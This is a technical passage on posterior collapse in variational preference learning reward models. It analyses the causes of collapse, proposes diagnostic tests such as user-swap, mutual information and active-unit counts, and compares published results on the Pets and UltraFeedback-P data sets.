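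*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear autoencoders with Gaussian output. Its derivation shows that the collapsed solution becomes stable when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. In a test on eight-dimensional synthetic data, the KL term fell to zero at the predicted noise variance. The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate noise setting, but multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as changing the noise. A reward network learns the scale of its scores, so the warning about fixed noise probably matters less for VPL.

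A saddle can still hold up training for a long time. The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows this for a minimal version of VPL. Take two equally common types of user and let every pair be contested. Code each choice as +1 if it is the one that the first type prefers, and as −1 otherwise. The encoder sees one context choice c and outputs z = a·c + s·ε, where a is the strength of the signal and ε is random noise. The decoder's score difference is w·z, so w measures its response to z. If users follow their type with probability r, the average product of the context choice and the target choice is ρ = (2r − 1)². For small score differences,

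expected log-likelihood ≈ −log 2 + ½ρwa − ⅛w²(a² + s²).

The gradients of the objective with respect to w and a are then

- for the decoder: ½ρa − ¼w(a² + s²);
- for the encoder: ½ρw − ¼w²a − βa.

Both vanish at w = a = 0. With s = 1, this point is a saddle if β is below ρ² = (2r − 1)⁴, the same limit as before for a context of one contested comparison. Below this limit, small values of w and a grow together, but each limits how fast the other can grow. For β close to zero, the growth rate is about 0.22 at r = 0.9, 0.05 at r = 0.75 and 0.0016 at r = 0.6. Leaving the collapsed point therefore takes roughly 140 times as long with the least consistent of these users as with the most consistent. It also takes longer when the encoder can't yet extract much information from the context, because this lowers ρ too. Real networks won't follow these rates exactly, but a training run can end near the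 saddle even when β is low enough for a better solution to exist.

### The explanations given for preference models

Kim and Kim suggest two factors behind the collapse they saw. One is that noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing varied texts into one vector make z unstable, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The other is that the decoder also receives the full prompt and responses, which they think let it raise the likelihood without z. A different explanation, from Koo and colleagues' *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, concerns federated learning, where each user's device, or client, trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server. They argue that a client has so few comparisons that the KL term dominates.

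Kim and Kim's weights were far below the limits on β, so the KL term added almost nothing to the loss in their runs. At the middle weight, three millionths, a code that distinguishes four equally common types adds about four millionths of a nat. Even a wasteful code of 1,000 nats would add only 0.003. SPL, their own method, reached about 61.5% accuracy on the four-type data, where VPL stayed at 57%. If the models were exactly as confident as their accuracy warrants, that difference would lower the prediction loss by about 0.017 nats per choice. The comparison shows that the data contained the information needed for this gain, but it doesn't prove that VPL's networks could have achieved it, because SPL uses a different decoder and posterior.

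The results at different KL weights also contradict the KL explanation. On the two-type data, every dimension was inactive at the smallest weight, while about 90% were active at a weight ten times as large. If the penalty had been the cause, the smallest weight should have caused the least collapse. Kim and Kim also raised the weight gradually from zero, on a cycle of 10,000 steps. With their batch size and two passes through the data, a run on UF-P takes only about 1,700 or 3,500 steps, so the weight never reached its set value. Some failure of optimisation is the more likely cause.

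Their own explanation fits better, but only partly. Label noise isn't necessary for collapse, since VPL collapsed on the four-type data both with a quarter of the labels flipped and with none flipped. A shortage of context comparisons doesn't look decisive either. When they gave the encoder two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, about 31% of the dimensions became active, but accuracy stayed at the level of a single-reward model. The remaining part of their explanation is that preferences are hard to infer from varied text. VPL could separate the two types in Pets, which has a single prompt and four animals, but not in UF-P.

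Even on Pets, a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed, while one with a 3-billion-parameter model did not. The users were the same, so the cause must lie in the model or its training. A more capable decoder is one possible cause, but changing the language model also changes the embeddings the encoder reads, and a Pets run lasts only about 250 steps. Kim and Kim say their two factors appear to cause the collapse, but these runs don't separate the two.

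The KL explanation is more plausible in the federated setting, where β is 0.01, more than 3,000 times Kim and Kim's middle weight. This value is below the limit for fairly consistent users and above it for very noisy ones. The written loss also sums the log-likelihood over all of a client's comparisons but has only one KL term, so the penalty would have more relative weight for clients with fewer comparisons. In the published algorithm, however, every batch has its own KL term, so the penalty's relative weight would depend on how the code averages over a batch rather than on how much data the client has.

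Another possible explanation, also an inference, is the design of that model. Half of the clients hold only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness, so the data need not contain any pair on which two clients disagree. The variable z also adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for option A over option B, whatever the two responses contain. Knowing that a client values helpfulness does not reveal whether A or B is the more helpful response. Unless one type's preferred responses appear more often in one position, neither perfect knowledge of the type nor more data would improve the predictions. The evidence for collapse is a set of plots in which the two groups of clients overlap, and these plots can't distinguish this explanation from a lack of data.

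Koo and colleagues also mention a problem closer to Kim and Kim's second factor. They write that the path through z receives little gradient when the frozen language model already gives one response a much higher probability than the other. If the model gives A a probability of 95%, for instance, the error is only 0.05 for a user who chooses A and 0.95 for a user who chooses B. But as long as z doesn't distinguish the two users, the decoder can't improve its prediction for one without worsening its prediction for the other.

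### From a noisy variable to a constant encoder

These causes can reinforce one another. In VPL, the loop would run roughly as follows.

1. At the start, the posterior means differ little between users and the samples are mostly noise. *λ-VAE* approximates the information in one dimension as ½ log(1 + S/s²), where S is the variance of the means across inputs and s² the noise variance. With S = 0.01 and s = 1, this is only 0.005 nats.
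2. The decoder quickly learns the preferences that users share, for which it needs only the text. Its response to z mostly adds random errors to the scores, so training reduces that response. In the minimal model, the term −¼w(a² + s²) does this.
3. A weaker response also weakens the gradient that reaches the encoder, ½ρw, and the encoder all but stops learning to tell users apart.
4. Because the signal in z doesn't improve, the decoder still gains little by responding to it, and its response stays small or shrinks further.

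The minimal model eventually learns to use z if β is below the limit. But a real run may end before z becomes useful, because the text path keeps fitting the remaining errors, perhaps by memorising them, and the learning rate falls on a schedule.

*λ-VAE* describes a similar loop in autoencoders, but one that the KL term starts. The KL term pushes each standard deviation s towards 1 with a force proportional to 1/s − s. With some decoders, the opposing likelihood gradient shrinks faster than this force as s approaches 1. The posterior then widens, noise obscures more of the signal, and the likelihood gradient weakens further. VPL's KL weights are tiny, so the noise present from the start seems a likelier trigger there.

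So far, the loop explains why the decoder ignores z, but not why the encoder's output becomes constant. Kim and Kim's posteriors drifted towards means of 0 and variances of 1, and the KL term is the only part of VPL's objective that pushes them there. Under plain gradient descent, it would be far too weak to cause this drift. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and β of three millionths, a mean that training could adjust directly would shrink by about one millionth of its size over 3,500 steps. Weight decay, which pulls all network weights towards zero, is also too weak, because at Kim and Kim's settings it would shrink them by less than 0.04% over the whole run.

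The optimiser may amplify the effect of a weak KL penalty. Kim and Kim used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If the likelihood gradient has vanished and only a small, steady KL gradient is left, this division can produce steps of almost normal length. A penalty that barely affects the objective's value could then still determine where the encoder ends up. This too is an inference. With Adam's usual settings, however, the running average changes slowly, and the divisor falls by only about two thirds in 2,000 steps. In runs as short as these, the mechanism would work only for weights whose likelihood gradients were tiny almost from the beginning.

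A developer can test this by repeating a collapsed run with β set to zero. If the means still drift to 0 and the variances to 1, something other than the KL term is moving them. If the posteriors keep differing between users but accuracy stays at the single-reward level, the decoder ignores z even without the KL penalty, and the penalty only makes the encoder constant afterwards.

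## Testing a trained model for collapse

A collapsed model's predictions do not depend on the user's context comparisons, so the tests below start with the predictions and then turn to the encoder to locate the fault. Statistics of the encoder alone cannot show that z improves the predictions. Most of the numbers below come from calculations, not published experiments. Many use the earlier example of two equally common types of user, with a quarter of pairs contested and users following their type 90% of the time.

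The first step is to check that the encoder's outputs are finite, because a NaN failure like the one in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* would make every comparison meaningless.

### Keep the target out of the context

If the target comparison is also among the context comparisons, the encoder's input includes the target's label, and z can carry that label to the decoder. This label leakage can make a model look personalised when it has learned nothing about its users.

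If the target comparison is in the context, a model can predict choices accurately even when users have no preferences. Suppose users choose by tossing a coin. The encoder subtracts each rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and averages the differences to get z. The decoder scores a response by taking the dot product of its embedding and z. The target's own difference always pushes the scores towards the recorded choice, while the other comparisons push in random directions. With eight comparisons and independent differences in 1,024 dimensions, the target's push is about twelve times the typical size of the others' combined push, so the model would predict nearly every choice correctly. Differences between real embeddings are correlated, which would make the effect weaker.

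Such a model would pass most of the tests below. It would be more accurate than a single-reward model, giving it another user's z would make its predictions worse, and swapping the choices would reverse z.

As written, Kim and Kim's objective and algorithm infer z from a set of a user's comparisons that includes the target comparison. Their accuracies of around 60% on UF-P suggest that the models gained little from this overlap. *VISTA* avoids it by splitting each person's answers into an observed context and a held-out set.

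An exact way to check whether the label of a target comparison reaches the encoder is to flip the recorded choice and rerun the whole pipeline with the same random noise. If the scores of the two responses change, the label has reached the encoder. Duplicates need a separate search, because a second record of the same pair by the same user also leaks the answer.

In *VISTA*'s search over 15 settings, nine runs ended with a validation loss below 0.1 and six with a loss near 0.5. The paper attributes the higher losses to a collapsed posterior, and a gap like this between runs is an easily checked first sign of collapse. A suspiciously low loss is another warning sign. If the loss is in nats per two-way choice, the best value, 0.03, means that at least 95% of the predictions were right, yet the same kind of model reached only about 63% on unseen answers in two of the paper's data sets. The loss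 may therefore include answers that the encoder had seen, or use a different scale.

### Accuracy on contested pairs

Train a single-reward model on the same comparisons and with the same backbone, the language model that supplies the embeddings. Then compare the two models on contested pairs held out from training:

gain = accuracy of the model with z − accuracy of the single-reward model.

In the two-type example, the single-reward model predicts 50% of contested choices correctly, and a model given every user's type predicts 90%. Only a quarter of pairs are contested, and accuracy on the rest is the same for both models, so this 40-point gain adds at most 10 points to overall accuracy. If z indicates the right type for three users in four, the overall gain is only 5 points.

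A personalised model can match the baseline's overall accuracy without having collapsed if few pairs are contested. If 5% are contested, perfect knowledge of the user adds 2 points to overall accuracy. With 1,000 test comparisons, each model's overall accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so an excellent model could look no better than the baseline. On the 50 of those comparisons that are contested, the gap between the two models would be 40 points, with a standard error of about 8.

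With simulated users, a developer can identify contested pairs from the users' known types. For real people, *VISTA* identifies contested questions by the entropy of the answers in its training data. A question counts as contested if its entropy is above 0.6 or 0.65 nats, depending on the data set. For a question with two options, at least 29% or 35% of people must have chosen the less popular one. Using answers from outside the test set prevents a developer from picking the questions on which the model happened to do well.

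This filter can keep pairs that split evenly only because people chose at random, and no model can gain anything on those. It can also discard the pairs that matter most to a small group. If 10% of users belong to a minority type, about 18% of choices on a contested pair go to the minority's preferred response. The entropy is then 0.47 nats, below either cut-off. On that pair, a single-reward model is right for 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's. Accuracy is worth reporting for each group where group membership is known.

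Accuracy also does not reflect changes in probability that leave the ranking the same. Suppose the context raises the probability that someone belongs to this minority from 10% to 40%. The predicted probability of the majority's response should fall from 82% to 58%, but the model still ranks that response first. Average log-likelihood reflects the improvement, so a developer should report it alongside accuracy.

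A weak baseline can make z look useful. On Pets, Kim and Kim's single-reward models scored 57% and 61%, far below the 92% expected from a model that had learned just the shared preferences, if all six pairings were equally common. Either most of the test pairs paired a dog with a cat, or the baselines had not learned the shared preferences. A useful second control is the same VPL network trained with z fixed at zero.

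One person's choices are not independent, so a test set with many comparisons from few people is less informative than its size suggests. *VISTA* computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole people instead of individual answers.

### Another user's z, and noise from the prior

For this test, keep the trained decoder and the target comparison but replace the user's z with that of another user. The average fall in log-likelihood is

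Δ = average of [log P(choice | own z) − log P(choice | other user's z)].

*VISTA* uses this comparison as its "shuffled" control. If neither the log-likelihood nor any predicted probability changes, the model has collapsed by the definition used here. The average absolute change in probability is also worth recording, because it distinguishes a decoder that ignores z from one that responds to z in ways that help as often as they hurt. Raw scores are unsuitable for this because z can shift them without changing any prediction.

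A fall in log-likelihood when z is replaced at random shows that the predictions depend on z, but it overstates the benefit of using z. With two equally common types, half of the replacements have the user's own type and change nothing, while the other half make the model confidently wrong. If the original z indicates the type perfectly, the average log-likelihood on contested pairs falls by 0.88 nats, but the advantage over a single-reward model is only 0.37 nats. A model that overfits its context could do worse than a single-reward model and still show a large fall.

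For this reason, *VISTA* also compares each person's predictions with a population control. On one data set this control uses the average z of the training users, and on another it sets z to zero. The decoder may never have received such a z in training, so its output may not be the best prediction for the population. A separately trained single-reward model avoids this problem.

Kim and Kim used random noise, drawn from the standard normal prior, instead of another user's z. Throughout training, they compared the log-probability of the choice given z with its log-probability given the noise. The difference persisted for SPL, their own method, but remained negligible for VPL.

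Replacing z with noise centred on zero can miss a collapse. Suppose the encoder gives every user the same posterior, centred on 3 in each dimension, which is possible when β is tiny. The decoder has adapted to values near 3, so the noise may make its predictions worse even though z contains nothing about the user. Replacing z with another user's z is safer because it would not make the predictions worse in this case.

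Either version needs enough draws to average out the noise in z. A developer should also run the test with whichever form of z the finished system will use, the posterior mean or a sample.

### KL divergence and the information in z

When the predictions do not depend on z, the next step is to check whether the encoder still distinguishes users. Ballou and colleagues recommend the KL divergence of each dimension as an easy way to spot partial collapse. For a standard normal prior, this is the average over users of ½ (μ² + s² − log s² − 1), the KL term given earlier.

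*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) uses the tolerance-based definition from *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, but requires the posterior to be close to the prior for only 95% of inputs. It plots the number of collapsed dimensions over a range of tolerances, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

The KL divergence can be large even when z contains no information. For example, if every user has a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 1.81 nats per dimension, or about 1,850 nats over 1,024 dimensions. Clapham and colleagues also point out that the variance terms can keep the KL divergence high when the means hardly vary.

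Small KL values can also mislead, because they add up. If each of 1,024 dimensions has a KL divergence just under 0.01 nats, every dimension counts as collapsed at a cut-off of 0.01. But the total is about 10 nats, and telling two equally common user types apart takes only 0.69 nats.

The number of collapsed dimensions also depends on the choice of axes. Dang and colleagues trained two linear autoencoders with five-dimensional codes in a setting where three dimensions should be superfluous. Three dimensions collapsed when the encoder learned the variances, but none did when the variances were fixed and equal. Their theorem explains that in the second case the useful signal still occupies fewer directions than there are dimensions, but those directions can lie at an angle to the axes, so every dimension carries part of the signal. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the posterior means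 show the number of directions regardless of the axes.

A model may need only a few active directions to represent its data. Dang and colleagues also analysed conditional autoencoders, in which the decoder produces an output y from z and an input x. In their linear model, a direction of z stays active only if it can explain enough of the variance in y that x leaves unexplained. The required amount is β times the variance of the decoder's noise. They then trained separate nonlinear models on handwritten ones, nines and sevens to complete an image of a digit from one quarter of it. The unexplained variance increased from ones to nines to sevens, and the number of collapsed dimensions decreased.

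In VPL's decoder, the prompt and responses play the role of x in a conditional autoencoder. If the text already predicts most choices, little remains for z to explain, and one direction in z is enough to distinguish two types of user. The analogy is loose because a conditional autoencoder's encoder takes y as input, whereas VPL's encoder should not receive the target choice.

To estimate the mutual information, which does not have this weakness of the KL divergence, draw one sample z from each user's posterior and compute

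I ≈ average over users of [log q(z | C) − log q̄(z)],

where q̄ is the average of all N users' posteriors. This estimate can never exceed log N. For the 400 evaluation samples in Kim and Kim's version of Pets, the ceiling is 6 nats. An encoder that gives every context its own code will reach it.

The code z may describe the texts a user was asked about rather than the user. Two dog lovers who answered questions about different texts can get very different values of z. One possible check, which I am suggesting and is not a published test, is to split each user's context comparisons into two halves and encode them separately. If z describes the person, the two codes should be closer to each other than to other users' codes. Another check is to train a simple classifier to predict a user's type or held-out choices from z, and test it on new users.

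Clapham and colleagues show that when the noise is the same for everyone, the earlier approximation for the information in a single dimension, ½ log(1 + S/s²), is an upper limit. It can be far too high when users fall into a few types. For two types with means of ±1 and s = 0.1, the approximation gives 2.3 nats, but a user's type contains only 0.69 nats.

### Active units

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the count of active units. For each dimension j of z, they compute the variance of the posterior mean across the data. For a reward model, this is

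Aⱼ = variance over users of μⱼ(C).

A dimension is active if Aⱼ exceeds a threshold. AU is the number or share of active dimensions. Burda and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, and Kim and Kim set it at 0.005.

Burda and colleagues gave two reasons for trusting the count. In every model they examined, the variances formed two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive dimensions also changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. That change was trivial for their models, which assigned images of digits a log-likelihood of about −85 nats, but it would matter in a reward model. In the two-type example, perfect knowledge of the type improves the log-likelihood by only 0.092 nats per comparison. The removal test is still useful for reward models, but it needs a much stricter tolerance.

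The exact threshold often matters little. Clapham and colleagues trained 180 autoencoders on images and compared the 0.01 rule with a criterion based on the entropy of the means. In the models with a clear split between active and collapsed dimensions, the two criteria classified 52 of about 5,900 dimensions differently. The gap between the groups was so wide that almost any threshold inside it gave the same result. But they note that both criteria depend on the scale of z, which a prior or something else has to constrain. VPL's prior constrains it only weakly when β is a few millionths.

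The scale can matter a great deal. Suppose z has 1,024 dimensions, and in each one the posterior means of the two types are +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the means is 0.0025, below Kim and Kim's threshold, so AU is 0% and the model has collapsed by their criterion. Yet across all dimensions together, the type means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, and a sample of z identifies the type more than 99.9% of the time.

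Doubling every mean and standard deviation and halving the decoder's weights on z leaves every prediction unchanged, but raises the variance of the means to 0.01 and AU to 100%. The KL term falls by about 320 nats, but with β at three millionths this changes the objective by less than 0.001 nats, so training only weakly favours one scale over the other. Rotating the original code instead, and adjusting the decoder to keep the predictions the same, can put the whole difference between the types into one dimension, which lowers AU to 0.1%.

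A histogram of log Aⱼ is more informative than the count because it shows whether there is a gap between the values. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio Aⱼ/sⱼ², but the ratio still depends on the choice of axes.

A high count also does not show that z helps. The posterior means may vary because the contexts contain different texts, and the decoder may ignore the variation. This would fit the VPL runs in which Kim and Kim found about 90% of dimensions active but no gain in accuracy. Even an encoder with random weights responds to differences in its input, so computing AU before training is a useful control. A high count after training means little if the count was already high before it.

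An inactive dimension may also retain traces of information. Clapham and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the content of images from the active dimensions alone, and then from all dimensions rescaled to the same variance. In one common type of autoencoder, including the collapsed dimensions raised accuracy by about six percentage points on two data sets. This information was in the posterior means. In samples of z, noise obscured it, and the collapsed dimensions gave only chance accuracy. VPL trains its decoder on samples, so these traces are unlikely to help the decoder.

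### The swap test

Kim and Kim tested whether the encoder responds to a user's choices at all. They constructed a swapped user by exchanging the chosen and rejected response in every context comparison, and passed both versions through the encoder. Writing ℓ for the log-variance, log s², they measured the root-mean-square differences

√(average over dimensions of (μ − μ_swap)²) and √(average over dimensions of (ℓ − ℓ_swap)²).

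They followed both quantities during training on Pets. In the collapsed run, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both fell to zero, and reversing every choice no longer affected the posterior. In the healthy run, with the 3-billion-parameter model, the means for the real and swapped user were similar at first, then diverged and settled at opposite signs (μ_swap ≈ −μ). The log-variances stayed nearly equal.

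The test needs no user types or second user. It can also reveal programming errors. If the differences are exactly zero from the first step, the choices are probably not reaching the encoder.

An unchanged posterior is strong evidence that the encoder ignores choices, provided that the developer compares the difference with the spread of the means across users and with s. A small difference alone could reflect a small scale. The developer should still check the result against the model's predictions. With the 8-billion-parameter model on Pets, VPL's average accuracy was 75%, against 61% for the single-reward model. That gap is hard to reconcile with an encoder that ignores choices, unless the baseline was poorly trained or the run in the swap experiment was unusual.

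A changed posterior is weaker evidence. In Pets, swapping a dog lover's comparisons produces a user who prefers rabbits to cats, cats to dogs, and dogs to birds, a ranking that no real user in the data has. An encoder could respond strongly to someone who puts rabbits above birds and still fail to tell dog lovers from cat lovers. Swapping only the comparisons on which user types disagree is a better test of whether the encoder can tell them apart, though with more than two types even this may produce a user who resembles none of them.

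The change of sign is not essential either, because adding the same constant to every user's z and adjusting the decoder to match would break the symmetry without changing the predictions. SPL includes a loss that rewards opposite means, so if a model trained with SPL passes this test, the result is not independent evidence against collapse.

The encoder can pass a test for collapse even when the decoder ignores z. Giving the decoder another user's z tests whether its predictions reverse on pairs that the two users rank differently.

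### Two-dimensional plots

Kim and Kim also used UMAP and t-SNE to plot each user's z in two dimensions, coloured by user type. For VPL, the two types formed separate clusters on Pets and merged into one on UF-P. These plots are easy to read but are the weakest evidence of the six, because UMAP and t-SNE are designed mainly to keep near neighbours together, and the picture can change with their settings and random starting point.

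z can carry information about users even when a plot of it shows a single cloud. Suppose one of 1,024 dimensions separates two types of user perfectly, with means of +1 and −1, while the others vary with the texts in the context and each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared distance averages about 512 between two users of the same type and about 516 between users of different types, with a standard deviation of about 23. A plot based on these distances would probably show no separation, although a decoder could read the type from the one informative dimension.

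Separate clusters don't prove that z is useful either. Posterior means of +0.05 and −0.05 can look distinct on a plot, but with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of z falls on the wrong side of zero 48% of the time. No plot of z can show whether the decoder uses it. A classifier tested on new users measures the separation more reliably from the same data.

### Telling the three states apart

The table gives the usual result of each test in each state, assuming no leakage.

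| Test | Constant encoder | Ignored variable | Used variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on contested pairs | Same as single-reward model | Same as single-reward model | Higher |
| Another user's z | No effect | No effect | Predictions get worse |
| Noise from the prior | No effect, unless the posterior is far from the prior | Usually no effect | Predictions get worse |
| KL divergence | Near zero, but can be large at tiny β | Often above zero | Above zero |
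| Mutual information | Zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Active units | 0% | Anything from 0% to 100% | Usually above 0%, but depends on scale |
| Swapped user | Posterior unchanged | Means may change | Means change |
| Two-dimensional plot | One cloud | One cloud or several | Often several |

If swapping in another user's z doesn't change the reward model's predictions, the mutual information between z and the users' data shows whether the encoder produces the same distribution for everyone or the reward model ignores differences in z. It doesn't show why training led to that result. Burda and colleagues investigated a similar question by continuing to train finished models with a different objective. When they switched an ordinary variational autoencoder to their importance-weighted objective, a tighter bound on the log-likelihood, its active units rose from 19 to 22. A model trained with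 that objective went from 25 to 23 after the opposite switch. They concluded that the objective mainly caused the inactive units, though optimisation also seemed to play a part.

A developer could adapt this experiment to VPL by taking a model that uses z, perhaps because it was first trained on users with very distinct preferences, and continuing to train it with the intended data and objective. If the model stops using z, either the objective favours collapse or training leads back to it. If it keeps using z and reaches a better objective value than the collapsed run, a better solution existed and the original training did not find it.

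## What the published training runs show

Two papers tested VPL on data sets with the same names and got conflicting results. Poddar and colleagues found that it beat a single-reward model by about 25 percentage points on data with two types of user. Kim and Kim found no gain with two types or with four, although their own method, SPL, did improve the four-type result. The papers' data differ, at least in the two-type version, but that can't fully explain the conflict, because a later attempt to train VPL on data much like Poddar and colleagues' failed in two runs out of three.

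### Pets and UltraFeedback-P

For Pets, Poddar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of the four animals. They drew pairs of sentences about different animals and labelled each pair by either the dog group's or the cat group's ranking. Each target pair comes with one to four context comparisons, all between a dog and a cat, so one is enough to identify the group. A second version of the data keeps only the dog-and-cat targets.

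UltraFeedback-P (UF-P) is made from UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 response pairs scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. UF-P-2 has one user who judges by helpfulness and one who judges by honesty, and UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four qualities. In UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair where the two users agreed or either had no preference, which left about 4,000 pairs per user. In UF-P-4, they removed the pairs where all four users agreed, and then each user's ties, which left about 7,500. Two of the four users can therefore still agree on a pair, so some context comparisons do not distinguish them.

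The context comparisons in UF-P come from a small fixed survey of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. Because the same pairs recur throughout training, the encoder only has to learn what the answers to them reveal. This is much easier than inferring preferences from arbitrary texts, and Poddar and colleagues list the fixed survey as a limitation. Kim and Kim also used a survey of 16 pairs, with at most eight in a context.

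The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-2 and Llama-2 rows come from Poddar and colleagues, and the Llama-3 rows come from Kim and Kim. All are averages over three random seeds except the Llama-2 row, which comes from a single run.

| Data | Language model | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.92 | 100 | – |
| Pets, contested pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.27 | 100 | – |
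| Pets | Llama-3.2 3B | 57.48 | 99.67 | 100 |
| Pets | Llama-3.1 8B | 60.74 | 75.33 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.84 | 74.75 | – |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-2 7B | 47.17 | 76.41 | – |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-3.2 3B | 62.25 | 62.37 | 63.28 |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-3.1 8B | 62.59 | 62.66 | 63.71 |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.48 | 61.49 | – |
| UF-P-4 | Llama-3.2 3B | 57.07 | 57.03 | 61.56 |
| UF-P-4 | Llama-3.1 8B | 57.40 | 57.14 | 62.21 |

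When Poddar and colleagues trained on the honesty user alone, they reached 77%, which is roughly what a model can achieve when it has only one person's preferences to learn. VPL came close to this on their UF-P-2. On UF-P-4 it closed only about a third of the gap between the single-reward model and 77%, so even the successful runs left much of the difference between the four users unexplained.

### How much could be chance

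Kim and Kim report the spread between seeds, which is often below 0.2 points. This spread measures how much the result changes when they retrain a model and test it on the same samples. It does not include variation from the choice of test samples, which is the larger source of error here.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). Kim and Kim's evaluation sets have 6,042 samples for UF-P-2 and 12,084 for UF-P-4, so the standard errors are about 0.62 and 0.45 percentage points. The standard errors of the difference between two models are 0.88 and 0.63 points if each model is treated as having its own test set.

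SPL beats the single-reward model on UF-P-4 by at least 4.4 points, or seven standard errors, so its lead is unlikely to be sampling noise. The samples may not be independent, because the set appears to contain the same 3,021 items once for each user type. Even if the four versions of an item carried no more information than one, the lead would still be about 3.5 standard errors.

SPL's lead of about one point on UF-P-2 is less certain. SPL and VPL judged the same samples, so the uncertainty in the lead depends on how often exactly one of them is right. For the 3B model, the lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if this happens on fewer than about 17% of the samples, and the paper doesn't report how often it does. SPL also beat VPL in all six combinations of model and β on UF-P-2, but this is weaker support than six independent results would be, because all six use the same evaluation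 samples.

None of the differences between VPL and the single-reward model on UF-P-2 or UF-P-4 is distinguishable from zero. Poddar and colleagues don't state the size of their test sets, but even with only 850 samples, a gap of 25 points would be about eleven standard errors.

### Two data sets called UF-P-2

The single-reward results show that the two versions of UF-P-2 are not the same. If two users disagree on every pair and both judge the same test pairs, any fixed ranking agrees with exactly one of them on each pair, so a single-reward model scores exactly 50%. Poddar and colleagues' baselines are near this value, though the 47.17% for Llama-2 implies that their two users did not have identical test pairs. Even a larger or better-trained single-reward model can't reach 62% on such data.

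Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 must therefore contain many pairs on which the types agree, unless the two types judged different pairs. If they judged the same pairs, a single-reward model is right on at most 1 − κ/2 of the choices, where κ is again the contested share. Its accuracy of 62.25% then implies that κ is at most about 75%. κ is about 55% under the more realistic assumption that the model predicts agreed choices as well as it predicts a single user's choices, which is 77% of the time.

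The sample counts also suggest that Kim and Kim did not apply the original filters. Their numbers imply 30,839 samples per type in both UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, counting training and evaluation together, whereas Poddar and colleagues' filters leave almost twice as many pairs per user in UF-P-4 as in UF-P-2. Copying pairs for use with several contexts could hide this difference, since eight copies of 4,000 pairs and four copies of 7,500 both come to about 30,000, but the total for UF-P-2 is not divisible by eight, and copying would be unlikely to produce exactly the same count in both sets.

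The cause of the difference is less clear. Kim and Kim cite the original data set and mention no filter. They write that the target type's score determines the winning and losing response for each prompt, which could mean that different types judged different pairs. They don't say how they handled tied scores. Poddar and colleagues' published code generates UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 with different options. One switch, `-c`, appears only in the command for UF-P-4, and the instructions don't explain it. If it controls part of the filtering, a small change to the command could produce quite different data. Both teams have released their data, so comparing the files would settle the question.

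The accuracies are weaker evidence for UF-P-4. After the original filter, three of the four users can still agree on a pair, and a single ranking is right 75% of the time on such a pair. A baseline could therefore reach 57% on either version, and the difference from 53.48% could come from a better language model.

Pairs on which the user types agree reduce the gain from knowing the user, but they don't explain why VPL and SPL gained so little. With κ at 55%, a model that identified the type and predicted each type's choices at the 77% rate would gain about 15 points on Kim and Kim's UF-P-2. VPL gained about a tenth of a point, and SPL about one. The possible gain would be smaller if ties received arbitrary labels or the types judged different pairs.

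### The KL weight

Poddar and colleagues list β = 0 for UF-P, the source of their best-known language results, and β = 0.0001 for Pets. With β = 0 the KL term disappears, so training never penalised the UF-P model for moving away from the prior, and the encoder could make its noise very small and give each context a nearly exact code. This removes one possible cause of collapse, but it also weakens the case for training a policy on values of z drawn from the prior, because the decoder may never have received such values. They trained policies only in their robot tasks, where β rose and fell between 0 and 1 over each quarter of the training, the prior was learned, and z had 8 to 32 dimensions. VPL outperformed the single-reward model in those tasks, including one in which 100 simulated users ranked five places to put a bowl.

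Kim and Kim tested three small positive values of β on UF-P, but not β = 0. The results are below. Accuracy is in per cent, and the active units are VPL's on UF-P-2. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units in any of these runs, while SPL had between 70% and 97% of its units active on both data sets.

| Model | β | VPL, UF-P-2 | Active units | SPL, UF-P-2 | VPL, UF-P-4 | SPL, UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
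| 3B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 62.04 | 0% | 62.59 | 56.91 | 61.52 |
| 3B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 62.37 | 88% | 63.28 | 57.03 | 61.56 |
| 3B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 62.29 | 14% | 62.69 | 57.00 | 61.62 |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁷ | 62.46 | 0% | 63.58 | 57.25 | 61.92 |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁶ | 62.66 | 91% | 63.71 | 57.14 | 62.21 |
| 8B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 62.54 | 91% | 63.43 | 57.18 | 62.46 |

Varying β a hundredfold changes VPL's accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point. Lowering β from 3×10⁻⁷ to zero seems unlikely to add another 12 points, because the smallest penalty is already negligible next to the prediction loss. A run with β set to exactly zero on Kim and Kim's data would still be useful to check whether the optimiser amplifies this small penalty.

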